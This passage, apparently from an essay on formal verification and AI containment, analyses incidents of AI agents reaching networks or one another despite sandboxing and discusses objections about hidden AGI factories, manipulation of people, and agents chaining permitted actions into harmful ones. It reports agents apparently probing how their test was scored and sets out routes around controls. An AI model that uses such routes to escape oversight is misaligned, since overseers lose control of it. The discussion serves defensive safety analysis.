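The first case involved wrong settings. A proof about a sandbox's code wouldn't prevent this, because correct code can still follow settings that connect it to the wrong network. But engineers can verify settings too. Suppose a test machine may contact a log server, which may contact an update server, which may contact the internet. Each permission seems reasonable, but together they could give the test machine a route to the internet. A program can look for such routes by following every chain of permitted connections from the test machine. The check is quick, since 1,000 machines have at most 999,000 connections between them, but it can't detect a connection that nobody has recorded.

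At Hugging Face, the assumption that the agents were isolated from one another was false. The relevant formal property, non-interference, requires that nothing one program does can change what another observes. The xv6 proof doesn't cover it. If a bug in the isolation software let the agents communicate, a proof of non-interference could have excluded it. If the developers had given all the agents access to some shared service, the software might have been working as specified. Likewise, proofs about Hugging Face's own code could exclude entry through a coding error, but not entry with a valid password that someone had left exposed.

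In the September incident, the filter may have let through a connection that its specification prohibited, which is a defect that verification could exclude. But if the agent used a route that the specification didn't mention, verifying the filter would have made no difference.

The three incidents show that a claim about containment has to cover the settings and any shared services as well as the code, though three cases can't show how often coding errors are to blame. The incidents also support the reader's view that verification supplements alignment, since a better sandbox limits what agents can do without changing what they try to do. METR's investigators thought the agents in July were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. Developers would want to correct that behaviour in training even if no agent could get out.

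### Objections to the infrastructure strategy

The reader thought that protecting infrastructure would be a partial solution at best, because an unaligned AGI could act outside it. It might build factories underground or away from Earth that copied themselves until it could take over. Omohundro agreed that a hidden AGI could be a huge problem. He suggested sensor networks that provably report only specified dangers, so that countries could monitor one another without exposing their secrets. His long-term designs would require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. He considered the period before then the most dangerous, and admitted that he didn't yet understand its dynamics very well.

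Omohundro noted that a small language model could already run on a $90 computer, so rules built into new processors would not control all AI. They could do more to limit the largest models, which need many specialised processors, but this requires nearly every manufacturer and government to take part, and no theorem can guarantee that they will. Verified infrastructure can't contain every AGI, but making power stations and laboratories harder to attack would still be valuable. People would have more time to notice an AGI that had to build its own factories than one that could seize existing ones.

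An AI could also get around a proof by manipulating people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and consider it risky to let small groups control dangerous systems. They propose to replace some human discretion with provable contracts, which can't be bribed. A contract could, for example, block the release of a pathogen from a laboratory until five people had signed. The theorem would guarantee that they had signed, but not that nobody had deceived them. Taking away people's power to override the contract would remove that weakness, but then nobody could intervene when the rule itself was wrong. Omohundro's wish for social mechanisms that resist manipulation goes beyond the narrow strategy, because nobody has a formal definition of manipulation that separates it from honest persuasion.

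Hatfield-Dodds objected on commercial grounds that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. This is a serious problem for the 2023 plan to replace neural networks, and the reply that networks lose their advantage after training is unproven for large models. The objection matters less for infrastructure, because nobody needs a neural network to check a signature or isolate one program from another. Verified software can be slower than ordinary software, as the *AxDafny* results show, but it doesn't have to be, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the existing xv6 kernel with only bug fixes and minor changes.

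Hatfield-Dodds also argued that keeping AI as a tool is unstable, because a user can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically, report the result and ask again. This loop turns the tool into an agent, so any safety claim that depends on the AI only answering questions fails. By contrast, a proof that a synthesiser requires signatures covers every sequence of requests, whether a person, a tool or an agent sends them.

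The loop does matter when each action is allowed but many together are harmful. Suppose a bank's software provably refuses any transfer above £10,000. An agent could make 1,000 permitted transfers and move £10 million. The bank needs to verify a property of the whole sequence, such as a daily limit of £20,000 per account. Its software can enforce this by keeping a running total, as the hospital pump does. If the agent controls 500 accounts, it can still move £10 million in a day, so the bank must also decide which accounts to count together.
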